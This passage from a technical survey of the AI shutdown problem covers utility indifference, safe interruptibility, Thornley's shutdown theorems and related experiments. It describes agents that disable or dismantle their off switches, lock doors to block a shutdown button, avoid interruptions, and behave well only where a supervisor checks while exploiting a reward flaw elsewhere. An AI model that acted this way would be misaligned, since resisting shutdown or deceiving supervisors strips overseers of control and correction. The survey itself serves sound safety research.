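A and B lead to the same chance of a press, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer B to A. C has a higher value than B in both value columns, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer C to B. Sane betting then requires it to prefer D to C, and weak indifference requires it to prefer A to D. These four preferences form a circle. The proof extends to any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

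The repaired agent escapes the circle by ranking the choices on the first column alone. It picks A, which means looking dangerous and betting on no press, although people will press the button nine times in ten and the expected value is only 0.1. An ordinary expected utility maximiser breaks the circle elsewhere. It rates B and D equally at 0.8 and prefers D to A, so it gives up the extra 0.1 to make a press unlikely, which is the interference the designers wanted to prevent.

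The proof shows that a cleverer correction term can't deliver both in every situation, so the designers have to decide how much bad betting to accept. It doesn't rule out a solution to the shutdown problem, and the paper recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways.

One commenter would willingly give up sane betting, and gives the example of an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies and win people's agreement, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. If a button press is almost impossible in both cases and U_N rewards speed, sane betting requires the AI to release the virus. This is a good reason not to treat the condition as a test of safety, though the problem comes as much from U_N as from the condition. Having the AI assume that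 the button won't be pressed doesn't solve this by itself, because the virus is still faster.

The same commenter proposes choosing the action that maximises

λ_N × E[U_N | do(no press)] + λ_S × E[U_S | do(press)],

with weights λ_N and λ_S that reflect the designers' initial worry about needing a shutdown. Because the weights are fixed, the agent can't gain by changing the chance of a press, and because the second term counts, it prepares for one. If U_S includes the loss from the earlier bet and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the agent turns the bet down. It would also turn it down if the real chance of a press were one in a million, when the bet is worth taking. So the agent still bets badly, but the designers choose the direction of the error. The commenter adds that no single utility function seems to represent this behaviour, and leaves open whether an agent able to modify itself would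 keep it.

Another objection raised under the proof is that indifference is the wrong aim, and that a corrigible agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to. The reply is that if such an agent also cares about staying on, it has a reason to keep its users from wanting to shut it down. It could do this by being helpful, or by letting them believe that it is.

### A button worth more as spare parts

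Bad bets make the repaired agent less useful, but people could perhaps limit the damage by restricting what it can bet with. Its lack of concern for the button is harder to contain. As Theorem 4 implied, the agent will dismantle the button if the parts are even slightly useful for its work. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) works out what the people in charge can lose as a result.

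In Carey's games, a human recommends actions to an AI system that is unsure what the human values. The system has the correct reward function in 90% of games, and in the other 10% a programming error has flipped a sign. Independently, the human's values take one of two forms with equal probability, and in one of them the faulty system's preferred course reduces the human's reward by 50. This combination occurs in 5% of games, so it lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. The system always obeys a shutdown instruction, but the human can give one only in certain "button states".

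If the system can't avoid the button state, the human can tell it to take a modest, safe action and then shut down. A working system follows the first instruction, which gives the human a reward of 1. A faulty one ignores it, reaches the button state and shuts down, which gives a reward of 0. The human's expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the system can avoid the button state, the faulty version does so, and the human's expected reward is negative whatever the human instructs.

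Carey then adds a deliberately simple form of utility indifference, in which shutting down gives the system the same reward it would expect from carrying on once it has reached the button state. If going around the button state loses the system a trivial amount of reward, the faulty system enters the state and shuts down, and the human can secure 0.9 again. If going around it brings a trivial gain, for example because the system can put the button's hardware to another use, the faulty system avoids the state and the expected reward is negative again. Whether the button works therefore depends on whether avoiding it brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain, and Carey argues that a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss.

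Carey objects that if the system is kept exactly indifferent at every moment, including about whether it reaches the button state, its choice is often undefined, because nothing in its goals favours either option. If the human broke all ties, there would be little point in giving the system any autonomy, because it would be tied between shutting down and its best alternative in every button state and would have to ask the human each time.

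Indifference removes the agent's motive to manipulate the button, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect it. Soares and colleagues want both, and their description of a corrigible agent includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell the programmers about them. Suppose the wire to the button comes loose, and fixing or reporting it would delay the agent's work by ten seconds. The indifferent agent does neither, so the button keeps working only if people check it themselves.

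Under a counterfactual design, an agent may go further and actively block access to its button. According to one objection to *Stop button towards a causal solution*, the proposal makes the AI respect people's wish to stop it only in hypothetical cases where an outside intervention causes that wish. In the objector's example, the AI sets up something lethal, the humans see this and want to shut it down, and the AI locks the doors that lead to its button and shields the button itself. The AI hasn't manipulated anyone's wishes, but on this reading of the design it can ignore the humans' wish to stop it, because that wish came from seeing what the AI did and not from an outside intervention.

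The designers could add a penalty for disabling the button. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties, because an agent that wants to resist will look for a method that the definition of "disabling" doesn't cover. They compare it to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. This objection is weaker for an indifferent agent, which doesn't set out to resist and would disable the button only to gain some other benefit. A penalty larger than that benefit would be enough in the cases the designers had foreseen, but in other cases the agent would still take the parts.

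## What does safe interruptibility prove, and does it cover an agent that can reach its off switch?

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns when people repeatedly stop it and, unlike utility indifference, doesn't change the agent's goals. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume that the operators have already written a correct reward function for the task. They ask how to keep the operators' interventions during training from teaching the agent something other than the task.

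### A robot that learns to stay indoors

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes. The operators wanted to keep the robot dry, but they unintentionally made carrying boxes less rewarding. In the same way, a robot that can reach its off switch may learn to disable it.

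Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias, so it is not a reliable remedy.

### The interruption scheme

Their solution is to override the agent's actions and leave its observations unchanged. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the agent had decided to do something different for a while. The scheme has three parts:

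- The initiation function, I, looks at everything that has happened so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might return 1 when a signal arrives from a remote control, or when the robot comes close to a cliff.
- A sequence of probabilities, θ_t, limits how often an interruption takes effect at step t.
- The interruption policy determines what the agent does meanwhile, such as backing away from the cliff or stopping all motion.

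At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t × I. Otherwise it follows its own policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy.

The limit θ_t has to stay below 1 because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation never finds out what else it could have done there. It also has to rise toward 1, so that the button eventually works almost every time. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ_t = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1, rises slowly enough. If c is 1, a press after a million steps still has about a 7% chance of doing nothing. Each step is a fresh draw, so holding the button down will soon work, but a single press at a critical moment may not.

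### Defining safe interruptibility

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from now on, with each later step's reward multiplied by a further discount factor, γ. Orseau and Armstrong let the interrupted agent run and compare two values after every step. One is what the best possible policy would earn from that point if nobody interrupted it again. The other is what the agent's base policy would earn from the same point, also without interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a schedule of θ_t rising to 1 for which

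(value of the best policy) − (value of the base policy) → 0.

The strong version of the definition requires this gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over all steps so far. Under the weak version, the agent can therefore keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

The interrupted agent is compared with the best policy starting from wherever the agent has ended up, because some mistakes are permanent. If the robot has driven off a cliff, no policy can get the reward that was available at the top, so the robot only has to do as well as any policy could from the bottom.

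### Avoiding the state where interruptions happen

A two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows how an agent can fail this test. In state s1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s2, while action b gives 0.9 and leads back to s1. In s2, action a gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a, and its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose interruptions take effect half the time in s2. The first step still earns 1. The second earns 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25, and all later steps together can add at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The total is at most 1.75, and it is lower if interruptions are more likely. An agent that keeps taking b in s1 earns 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8 and never enters s2.

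An agent that takes the interruptions into account and maximises its reward therefore learns to stay in s1, avoiding the one place where people can interrupt it. Its policy is worth 1.8 at every step, while the best uninterrupted policy is worth 2. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so this agent fails even the weak version.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that keep a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward for taking a certain action in a certain state and carrying on from there. Suppose the agent takes an action, earns r and arrives in a new state. Both algorithms then move the entry for that action toward a target:

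- Q-learning: r + γ × (the largest entry for the new state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the entry for the action the agent actually takes next)

Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, so it learns the value of the best behaviour whatever the agent does. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including interruptions.

In the two-state example, the entry for a in s2 is 2 when nobody interrupts. The forced action b earns 0 and then at most 0.5 × 2, so its entry is at most 1. Q-learning uses the larger entry for the next state, so it values a in s1 at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b in s1 at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. It therefore chooses a and goes to s2. The low entry for b in s2 doesn't reduce the value of going there, because the agent would have chosen a. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including forced ones. With interruptions half the time, it uses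 at most (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 for s2 and values a in s1 at no more than 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 it gets by staying away from s2.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term in its update. In their version, Safe Sarsa, the target uses a next action drawn from the agent's base policy, even if an interruption has just forced a different action. The value of a in s1 then rises to 2, as in Q-learning.

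"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa satisfy the strong version of safe interruptibility, and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one. The positive results require bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent also has to try every action in every state infinitely often, while exploring less and less over time. The theorems are for agents that keep learning while people use and interrupt them. If an agent can finish training before it is used, it would be simpler to add the override afterwards.

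### A universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong study idealised agents that no computer could run to find out whether safe interruptibility is possible in a much wider range of environments. AIXI, a planner that considers every computable environment, is a poor candidate. It is optimal only relative to its prior, the probabilities it assigns to environments before observing anything. Without extra exploration, it may never approach the best policy even on average, so it can fail the test even if it is never interrupted.

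Orseau and Armstrong use an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter designed for computable, deterministic environments. The agent has a fixed list of possible environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has observed. It occasionally explores with bursts of random actions, which grow longer over time. Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts more frequent, which allows the button to become reliable sooner. After a million steps, a press would still have about a 38% chance of doing nothing at the original rate, compared with about 7% at the new one.

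The modified agent provably satisfies the weak version. After some finite time, the agent settles on an environment that its observations never rule out. Suppose this environment is wrong in a way that keeps reducing the agent's reward. Then some short sequence of actions would expose the error, and an uninterrupted burst of exploration will eventually contain that sequence by chance. The agent would then drop the environment, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it. The bursts also become rare enough that the average reward lost to them approaches zero.

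Orseau and Armstrong offer this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

### Learning from other agents' interruptions

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem returns when several agents learn side by side. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam often takes control to brake, unless Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

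With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the optimality test with two conditions. The first is that exploration never stops, even as the button becomes reliable. The second is that updates to an agent's value estimates don't depend on how likely interruptions are, given the current estimates, the state and the action. Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent observes everyone's actions, but not if agents observe only their own, because their updates then treat the effects of another agent's interruption as part of the environment.

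The agents can recover the property if they receive a signal whenever any of them is being interrupted and discard those steps. Discarding them is safe here because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens next. If trainers instead discarded every step that ended in a particular state, the agents would learn that the state was unreachable. Discarding steps in the warehouse risks this kind of bias.

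### Where the proof puts the off switch

The universal agent plans far ahead but still doesn't resist interruption, because Orseau and Armstrong make the override part of the agent, not of the environment. They define it with I and θ_t, which give the chance that a press takes effect, and they don't model the person who decides whether to press. The environments on the universal agent's list describe only what follows from each action, so they can't represent the agent choosing one action and performing another. The agent therefore plans as if it will carry out whatever it chooses, much as an indifferent agent plans as if no press will come.

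Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that foresees one before anybody has ever stopped it. The theorem partly answers this objection, because it covers the universal agent, which has foresight. But it covers only interruptions that override the agent's actions. If people stop the robot by taking out its battery, its rewards end because of an event in the world. Its model can include that event, which gives it an ordinary reason to guard the battery. An agent that understands its off switch will usually know of several ways people could stop it, and the theorem covers only one of them.

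Even for that one, the theorem doesn't prove that the agent will leave the button alone. Like an indifferent agent, it neither gains nor loses by disabling the button, so it may still dismantle the button for parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard. It defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. That resembles Orseau and Armstrong's arrangement, but their theorems concern only what the agent learns to pursue and don't limit what it can reach.

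The conditions on exploration also cause a problem for an agent that can reach its switch. Q-learning has to try every action in every state infinitely often, including any that disables the switch. This does no lasting harm in the theorem, which assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent always gets back to a working switch. A real robot that crushes its receiver may have no way to restore it. The theorem for the universal agent allows permanent mistakes, but it compares policies from whatever situation the agent is already in. An agent that breaks its receiver during a random burst of exploration, and does its job perfectly from then on, still meets the theorem's standard.

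The theorems don't fit a final shutdown well either, because they describe interruptions that end, after which the agent continues exploring. The override replaces only the agent's own actions, so a subagent it has already started will keep running. Yudkowsky adds that an advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to preserve it.

This work assumes a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues want a button because they distrust U_N. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent converges on the best policy for the wrong reward. People can stop it each time, but it doesn't learn from being stopped and will try again at the next opportunity.

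### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small test of these predictions. An agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. On its way it passes through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends. Stepping on a button elsewhere disables the interruption but makes the route longer. An agent that is held loses up to 100 points, so it earns the most on average by taking the detour to the button. A hidden performance score counts only the episodes without an interruption, and the extra steps of the detour lower that score.

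The experimenters trained two deep learning algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded after an interruption. When an interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, the program had to record "up", and the experimenters had to change their implementation to make it do so. If the program records "left", the interruption appears in the data as a property of the environment, in which moving left from that cell sometimes fails for the rest of the episode. An off-policy algorithm learns such properties, so it could then learn to go and press the button.

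### Modified actions and four kinds of learner

Langlois and Everitt generalise the interruption scheme in what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They add a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the current state and the agent's whole policy. Because it can depend on the whole policy, the function can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's program, or tests it elsewhere, before letting it act.

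With this model they characterise four objectives that learning algorithms pursue:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They find the best policy with the modifications taken into account.
- Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions.
- Virtual Sarsa, which corresponds to Safe Sarsa, converges to that same policy.
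- Empirical Sarsa, which corresponds to ordinary Sarsa, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one. In some environments it has no stable solution at all.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. This is why, in their off-switch gridworld, only Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed its results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but that isn't the deciding factor, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

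They also distinguish two ways an agent can escape a modification. It can move to states where people are less able to intervene, for example by hiding or disabling a switch, or it can change its own policy so that it looks harmless to the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive only for the first, while evolution strategies create an incentive for both.

A second experiment separates the two. The agent chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times,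 and it learned the same policy every time. The last column is the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
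| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scores higher by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. The supervisor repeatedly catches Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, but they never change their behaviour, as safe interruptibility predicts when the reward is wrong. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer these two agents because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

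As the whisky gridworld showed, the same algorithms also ignore changes that they ought to avoid. Designers can handle both cases by choosing which changes to record as overrides and which as events in the world. For the whisky, the program would record the move the agent intended, so that the stumbling counts as a consequence of drinking. An override can be re-described as an event in this way only if it depends on nothing more than what the agent's policy would do in its current state. The supervisor in the simulation experiment looks at what the policy would do elsewhere, so its override can't be re-described this way.

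### Policy-gradient methods

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy-search methods as the doubtful case. These methods adjust the policy directly rather than reading the best action off a table. One family of them, policy-gradient methods, makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. Developers now commonly use policy-gradient methods to train large language models, so the open question matters more than it did in 2016.

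The early evidence is unfavourable. A2C, which disabled its interruption in the gridworld, is a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, in a game with three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment in this game tends to execute options to which the policy gives a low probability. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always selected the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly selected the worst and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its selections about evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54, below all the others. It neither ignored the environment's modification of its actions nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to later work.

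According to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), an override acts as a mask in policy-gradient training, which means the learner gets no signal from steps at which something else chose the action. It still gets a signal from the steps before the override, so this masking is not the same as safe interruptibility.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, make this precise. They train simulated walking robots together with a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designers consider safe. They prove that the correct gradient for this combination is the average, over episodes, of

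(sum of ∇ log π over the robot's own steps) × (return of the whole episode).

Here ∇ log π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return is the episode's total discounted reward. The sum leaves out the controller's steps, but the return includes the rewards from during and after a takeover. If takeovers tend to lower the return, the learner becomes less likely to take the actions that led to them.

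In the two-state example, suppose people take over every time the agent enters s2. Taking action a in s1 then earns 1, then 0, then at most 0.5 from all later steps, for a total of at most 1.5. Staying in s1 earns 1.8. The gradient therefore favours staying, and the agent learns to avoid the interruption even though the sum never included an overridden action.

Daneshmand and colleagues want this behaviour. They expect the recovery controller to remain in use after training, so they optimise the return with takeovers included. They also bound the difference between this return and the one the robot would earn alone, and the bound shrinks as the safe region grows and takeovers become rarer. The 2016 guarantee, by contrast, holds even when interruptions are frequent. A common way to learn about one policy from data that another produced is to reweight each step by the ratio of the two policies'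 action probabilities. As Daneshmand and colleagues point out, this ratio is undefined if the controller always takes one fixed action, and an instruction to stop usually prescribes a fixed action.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) goes further and treats avoidance as a source of improvement. It describes training on interventions as adding a penalty to the reward. If experts step in whenever a policy does something they wouldn't do, a policy that learns to avoid their interventions will act more like them. This is reasonable for a robot that can avoid an emergency stop only by working well. But if an agent can also hide its mistakes or disable the switch, the same penalty encourages it to do those things too.

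None of these results shows that a policy-gradient learner comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. If developers interrupt a language model during training, and the interruptions lower the reward for the episode, training favours whatever made interruptions less likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a proposal that would avoid this by continuing each interrupted episode in simulation and letting the agent learn from the reward it would have received. This could work with any learning algorithm, but the simulation must predict that reward fairly accurately, and the agent must not be able to tell when the simulation has begun.

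### Interruptions that the agent should expect

Orseau and Armstrong also left open the problem of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown for an hour at two o'clock every night. The agent shouldn't resist these, but it should prepare for them. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it may pick up a stack of glass a minute before the shutdown. This is the same fault that leads an indifferent agent to make bad bets. It follows from the definition of safe interruptibility, which requires the agent to approach the best policy for a world without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that the problem may need a completely different solution.

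*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in simulated drones. The drones' navigation policies keep a running memory of nearby traffic because the sensors show only part of it. When a pilot or a collision-avoidance system temporarily takes over, the memory keeps updating, but on a flight path that the policy didn't choose, and the risk of collision rises after the policy regains control. Conrad and colleagues tested three network designs that receive information about the interruption. The best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard network, and did no worse when there were no interruptions.

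These drones handle interruption better because they have information about it, whereas Orseau and Armstrong get their guarantee by keeping interruption out of what the agent learns. Conrad and colleagues study how well a policy resumes control, not whether it learns to avoid losing control.

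## Why do the shutdown theorems say that useful agents will try to control the button?

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility both produce agents that plan as if nobody will press the button. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that do take a press into account. He intends them as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent won't try to control its button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

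### Three actions and three probabilities

Thornley describes an agent's possible lives as trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that run from the agent's start to its shutdown. The agent is usually unsure which trajectory an action will lead to, so each action gives it a lottery, which is a set of trajectories with the probability the agent assigns to each. The agent has preferences between lotteries, but these need not come from calculating expected utility.

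In what Thornley calls a "shutdown-influencing state", the agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, people keep full control of the button, and the agent expects a press with probability g. Prevent lowers this probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. The worked example about continued work had the same structure, with f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, but there interference also reduced the value of the work. Here the agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens if the button is or isn't pressed.

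These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so the set-up assumes that the agent knows about its button. The theorem doesn't apply to MuZero, because MuZero has no such beliefs. It also doesn't apply to Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent when people override its actions, because that agent expects to carry out whatever it chooses.

### The First Theorem

The First Theorem has six conditions:

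- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step in each state that might follow, and uses these predictions to work out what each action offers now.
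- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.

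An agent that meets all six conditions reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects when the button is not pressed to what it expects when the button is pressed, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers a life with ten facts to a life with four. It has found four so far. Whichever action it takes now, it will finish with ten if nobody presses the button and four if somebody does. The agent is indifferent to the action itself, so Prevent, Leave and Cause differ for it only in their chances of these two outcomes. By Backward Induction, Prevent gives it a 90% chance of ten facts, Leave a 50% chance and Cause a 10% chance. By Better Chances, it prefers Prevent to the other two. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one, so it chooses Prevent.

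The proof holds for a difference of any size. Because the agent loses nothing by interfering, it would also choose Prevent to gain a single fact or to lower the chance of a press from 50% to 49%.

If the agent has no preference between the ten-fact life and the four-fact life, the theorem does not imply either kind of interference. Better Chances then implies that the agent also has no preference among the three actions. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often a useful agent lacks such a preference.

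### Why a discriminating agent usually has a preference

The Second Theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness. Given any two lotteries, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem states that if such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers anything even slightly better than X to Y, and anything even slightly better than Y to X. It also prefers Y to anything worse than X, and X to anything worse than Y.

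Thornley applies this to a fact-discovering agent that might live a short or long life and find zero to five facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It prefers a long life with three facts to a long life with two, so by Transitivity it also prefers the long life with three facts to the short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so it prefers one length or the other in at least 30.

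The proportion rises as the agent draws finer distinctions. With 100 possible numbers of facts there are 10,000 pairs, and the agent has a preference in at least 9,900. Thornley concludes that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed. The First Theorem implies that the agent will then try to bring about the outcome it prefers when it can do so without giving anything up. A real agent doesn't need preferences this tidy to be useful, but it does need to prefer more facts to fewer in most comparisons between lives of the same length.

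### How much a patient agent will pay

An agent that interferes with its button usually loses time it could have spent on its work. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns whether this loss would be enough to keep a useful agent from interfering.

Thornley lists the utility an agent gets at each step and writes "shutdown" at the step where a button press shuts it down. If each fact the agent finds counts as one unit of utility, ⟨50, shutdown⟩ means the agent finds 50 facts at the first step and shuts down at the second. This notation requires Pareto Indifference, meaning the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness.

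The remaining assumption is patience. A patient agent will give up some utility now for enough utility later, and will refuse a gain now that costs it too much later. Suppose an agent prefers ⟨45, 30⟩ to ⟨50, 20⟩, and prefers ⟨50, 20⟩ to ⟨55, 10⟩. Because its preferences are complete, it must be able to compare ⟨50, 20⟩ with ⟨50, shutdown⟩:

- If it likes ⟨50, 20⟩ at least as much, it prefers ⟨45, 30⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will accept five fewer facts at the first step in a life that avoids shutdown at the second.
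- If it likes ⟨50, shutdown⟩ at least as much, it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨55, 10⟩. It will accept five fewer facts at the first step in a life that ends in shutdown at the second.

More patient agents will give up more to control the button. Thornley's example is an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It is also indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after one more step in which it finds nothing. This agent will give up all 50 facts at the first step if that prevents a shutdown at the second and lets it find the 101. A perfectly patient agent, which values a fact equally whenever it finds it, would give up 100 facts.

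Designers could make an agent less patient by reducing the reward for later results. This would also make it less useful, since most worthwhile tasks require some sacrifice now for a benefit later. Thornley thinks the approach has promise, but only if people can ensure that interfering with the button always requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

The Third Theorem compares whole trajectories. It proves that the agent would accept a certain exchange, but not that any action will make such an exchange possible. Thornley therefore says only that the result "suggests" that patient agents will spend resources on controlling the button.

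### Which conditions could fail?

Thornley asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate each condition, and whether violating it would keep the agent from interfering with the button. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition | Theorem | Is it about the button? | Thornley's assessment of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | First | Yes, when it is applied to a possible press | An agent that can't think one step ahead is unlikely to be useful |
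| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Yes | A natural candidate, but training can't give real assurance |
| Better Chances | First | No | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | No | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Transitivity | All three | No | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
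| Option Set Independence | All three | No | Armstrong's correction breaks it and shows some promise |
| Completeness | Second and Third | No | A possible solution that he develops in later work |
| Patience | Third | No | Feasible, but it makes the agent less useful |

Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence because it ties the value of shutdown to what the agent could otherwise have achieved. The same shutdown can be worth 10 units of work in one situation and 30 in another.

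Thornley's assessment of Backward Induction is arguably too quick, because an agent can look ahead in everything except what concerns its button. The repaired indifferent agent, which plans under do(no press), does this and is still useful for many tasks, although it makes bad bets.

### Can training make an agent averse to manipulation?

The most direct way to avoid the First Theorem's conclusion is to make the agent dislike interfering with the button. In Thornley's example of how to train this, the designers place the agent where it can block someone's access to the button and give it a lower reward when it does. After enough episodes, it reliably lets the person reach the button.

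The designers would then know that the agent avoids this method of interference. It could still hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, get other agents to block it or build a decoy. Designers can train against each method they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to manipulation or only separate aversions to the methods covered in training. Thornley considers the second a real possibility, because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulating a button. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may also be willing to give up a good deal to find a method that training didn't cover.

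The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, and interference lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. If continued work is worth at most 10 during training, interference gains the agent at most 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an aversion of 5 and one of 500 produce identical behaviour. If the agent later finds work worth 100, interference gains it 40, which outweighs the weaker aversion but not the stronger one.

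### Thorstad's objection: what a request changes

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's proof but denies that it describes an agent that people have asked to stop. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until Thorstad tells him to drop it, and then he prefers to drop it. The theorem concerns unconditional preferences, like the dog's initial preference for eating it, whereas the shutdown problem concerns what an agent prefers after a request.

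Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model in which people may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses among its three actions. The request can change the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it continues. Suppose continued work is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent starts with a catastrophe probability of one in a thousand, so it values continuing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 and wants to stay on. Suppose also that people request a shutdown in 90% of the cases that are heading for catastrophe and in 1% of the others. After a request, the probability of catastrophe is

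(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

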